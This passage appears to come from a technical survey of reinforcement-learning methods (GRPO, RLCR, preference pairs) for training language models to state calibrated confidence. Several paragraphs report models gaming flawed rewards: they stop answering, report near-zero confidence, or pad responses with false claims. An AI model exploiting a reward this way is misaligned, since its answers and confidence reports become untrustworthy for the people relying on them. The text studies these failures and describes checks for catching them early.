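With more than two outcomes, the division can make forecasts too extreme, but it can also make them too flat or shift probability from one outcome to another. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that, in large groups, it has the same effect as dividing each outcome's true probability by the spread of scores under that outcome, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

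They trained a 106-billion-parameter model to search old news and forecast events that had since been resolved. Without the division, its average Brier score on one benchmark rose from −0.731 to −0.626. In a separate comparison, the division worsened proper scores but left the accuracy of the most likely outcome largely unchanged. So this problem, at least, also occurs in large models.

### Separate updates for answers and confidence

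Even without the division, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, whether it belongs to the answer or to the model's stated confidence in that answer. This causes a problem under RLCR, which adds the Brier score to a reward for correctness. With a stated confidence of 0.2, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.36 and a wrong answer gets −0.04. If a group contains both, GRPO reinforces the 0.2 stated after the correct answer, although a higher confidence would have scored better. This error averages out over many samples, but it makes confidence harder to learn.

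Pavlenko and colleagues instead compute one advantage for the answer, based on correctness, and another for the confidence statement, based on its score. Each advantage affects only its own part of the text. They compare confidence statements within two separate groups, those that follow correct answers and those that follow wrong ones. This is valid because the answer is already fixed when the model states its confidence. They also don't divide by the standard deviation.

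The method performed about as well as RLCR. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a calibration error of 0.030 and an accuracy of 67.9% under this method, compared with 0.059 and 68.7% under RLCR. A 7-billion-parameter base model had nearly identical accuracy under both methods and slightly better calibration under this one. On much harder competition problems, its calibration was worse, with an error of 0.126 compared with 0.092.

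Separate advantages helped most clearly with the logarithmic rule. When the researchers added the logarithmic score to the correctness reward, ordinary GRPO often produced a model that declined to answer and reported almost zero confidence. With separate advantages, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 76.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03, though it took twice as many training steps as with the Brier score. The answer itself received no reward for being easy to forecast, as when Damani and colleagues scored only the text after the answer.

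But small subgroups can introduce a new bias. Suppose 29 of 32 answers are correct. Each subgroup's average includes the response being judged, which reduces the total weight of the correct answers from 29 to 28 and the weight of the wrong ones from 3 to 2. If the model can't tell which answers are wrong, the update favors a confidence of 28/30, or 0.93, when the true value is 0.91. A single wrong answer would have no effect, because its reward would equal its subgroup's average. Pavlenko and colleagues acknowledge that rare outcomes make their estimates less reliable.

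*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also separates the two objectives, and reports steadier updates and less extreme confidence than with RLCR.

### Confidence in individual claims

A biography may contain dozens of claims, so one confidence value for the whole text isn't very useful. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to list its claims and state its confidence in each. They first tried GRPO with a combined reward for correct claims and good Brier scores. About 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9.

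They blame this partly on the growing share of correct claims during training, which made high confidence a good guess. They also argue that comparing whole responses gives a weak signal about calibration. Two responses to the same prompt contain different claims, so their rewards differ mainly because one has more correct claims. The combined reward may also have been flawed because it rewarded adding false claims. With the 0.6 penalty per claim in their main experiments, even a false claim with zero confidence would earn 0.4.

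Their alternative compares two versions of the same response. A larger model rewrites the response, keeping its claims but raising the confidence in correct ones and lowering it in incorrect ones. Direct preference optimization then makes the preferred version more likely relative to the other. Afterwards, they use GRPO to improve the claims, without applying its reward to the tokens that express confidence.

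| Training | Correct claims | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 78.1% | 0.605 | −0.200 |
| Combined reward, best AUROC | 83.9% | 0.621 | −0.188 |
| Preference pairs | 82.5% | 0.648 | −0.214 |
| Preference pairs, then GRPO on claims | 84.4% | 0.667 | −0.195 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The preference method ranked claims better, which helps in deciding which ones to leave out. But the combined reward had a better Brier score, so it was arguably the better choice for anyone who needs the stated numbers to be accurate. Preference training also doesn't guarantee that the true probability is the best report, as a proper reward would. The larger model was instructed to assign more than 0.8 to supported claims, about 0.5 to inconclusive ones and nearly 0 to unsupported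 ones.

### Checking the update

A correct update does not fix a flawed reward. The models trained on the Brier score alone gave up answering even though their training did not use the division. A designer therefore has to check the reward for incentives to manipulate outcomes before checking whether the algorithm follows the reward.

The easiest way to check the update is to run a simulation with known probabilities, like Bereket and Leskovec's with 20 categories. If forecasts don't settle near the true values in the simulation, the designer has no reason to trust them on real questions. The simulation should use the same group size and normalization as the real run. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), such a calculation for a reward that encourages varied answers predicted that the division would move the end point of training from 0.875 to 0.686 with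 groups of four, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695.

When a reward has several parts, the designer should measure how much each part contributes to the differences within a group, especially in groups where every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Averages over the whole batch can hide each part's contribution. The designer can also do a second run with a tenth of the side reward's coefficient. If the side reward's share of the update doesn't shrink, the coefficient isn't limiting its influence. Replacing the side reward with noise, or shuffling its training targets, tests whether any benefit comes from its content.

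Training logs should include accuracy alongside a proper score on held-out questions, and list each part of the reward separately. Wang also tested a warning rule based on less varied behavior, nearly perfect predictions and episodes that run to the time limit. It flagged all three collapses in the test set 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. Early warning matters because removing the division from an agent that had already collapsed did not restore any success in 50 more steps.
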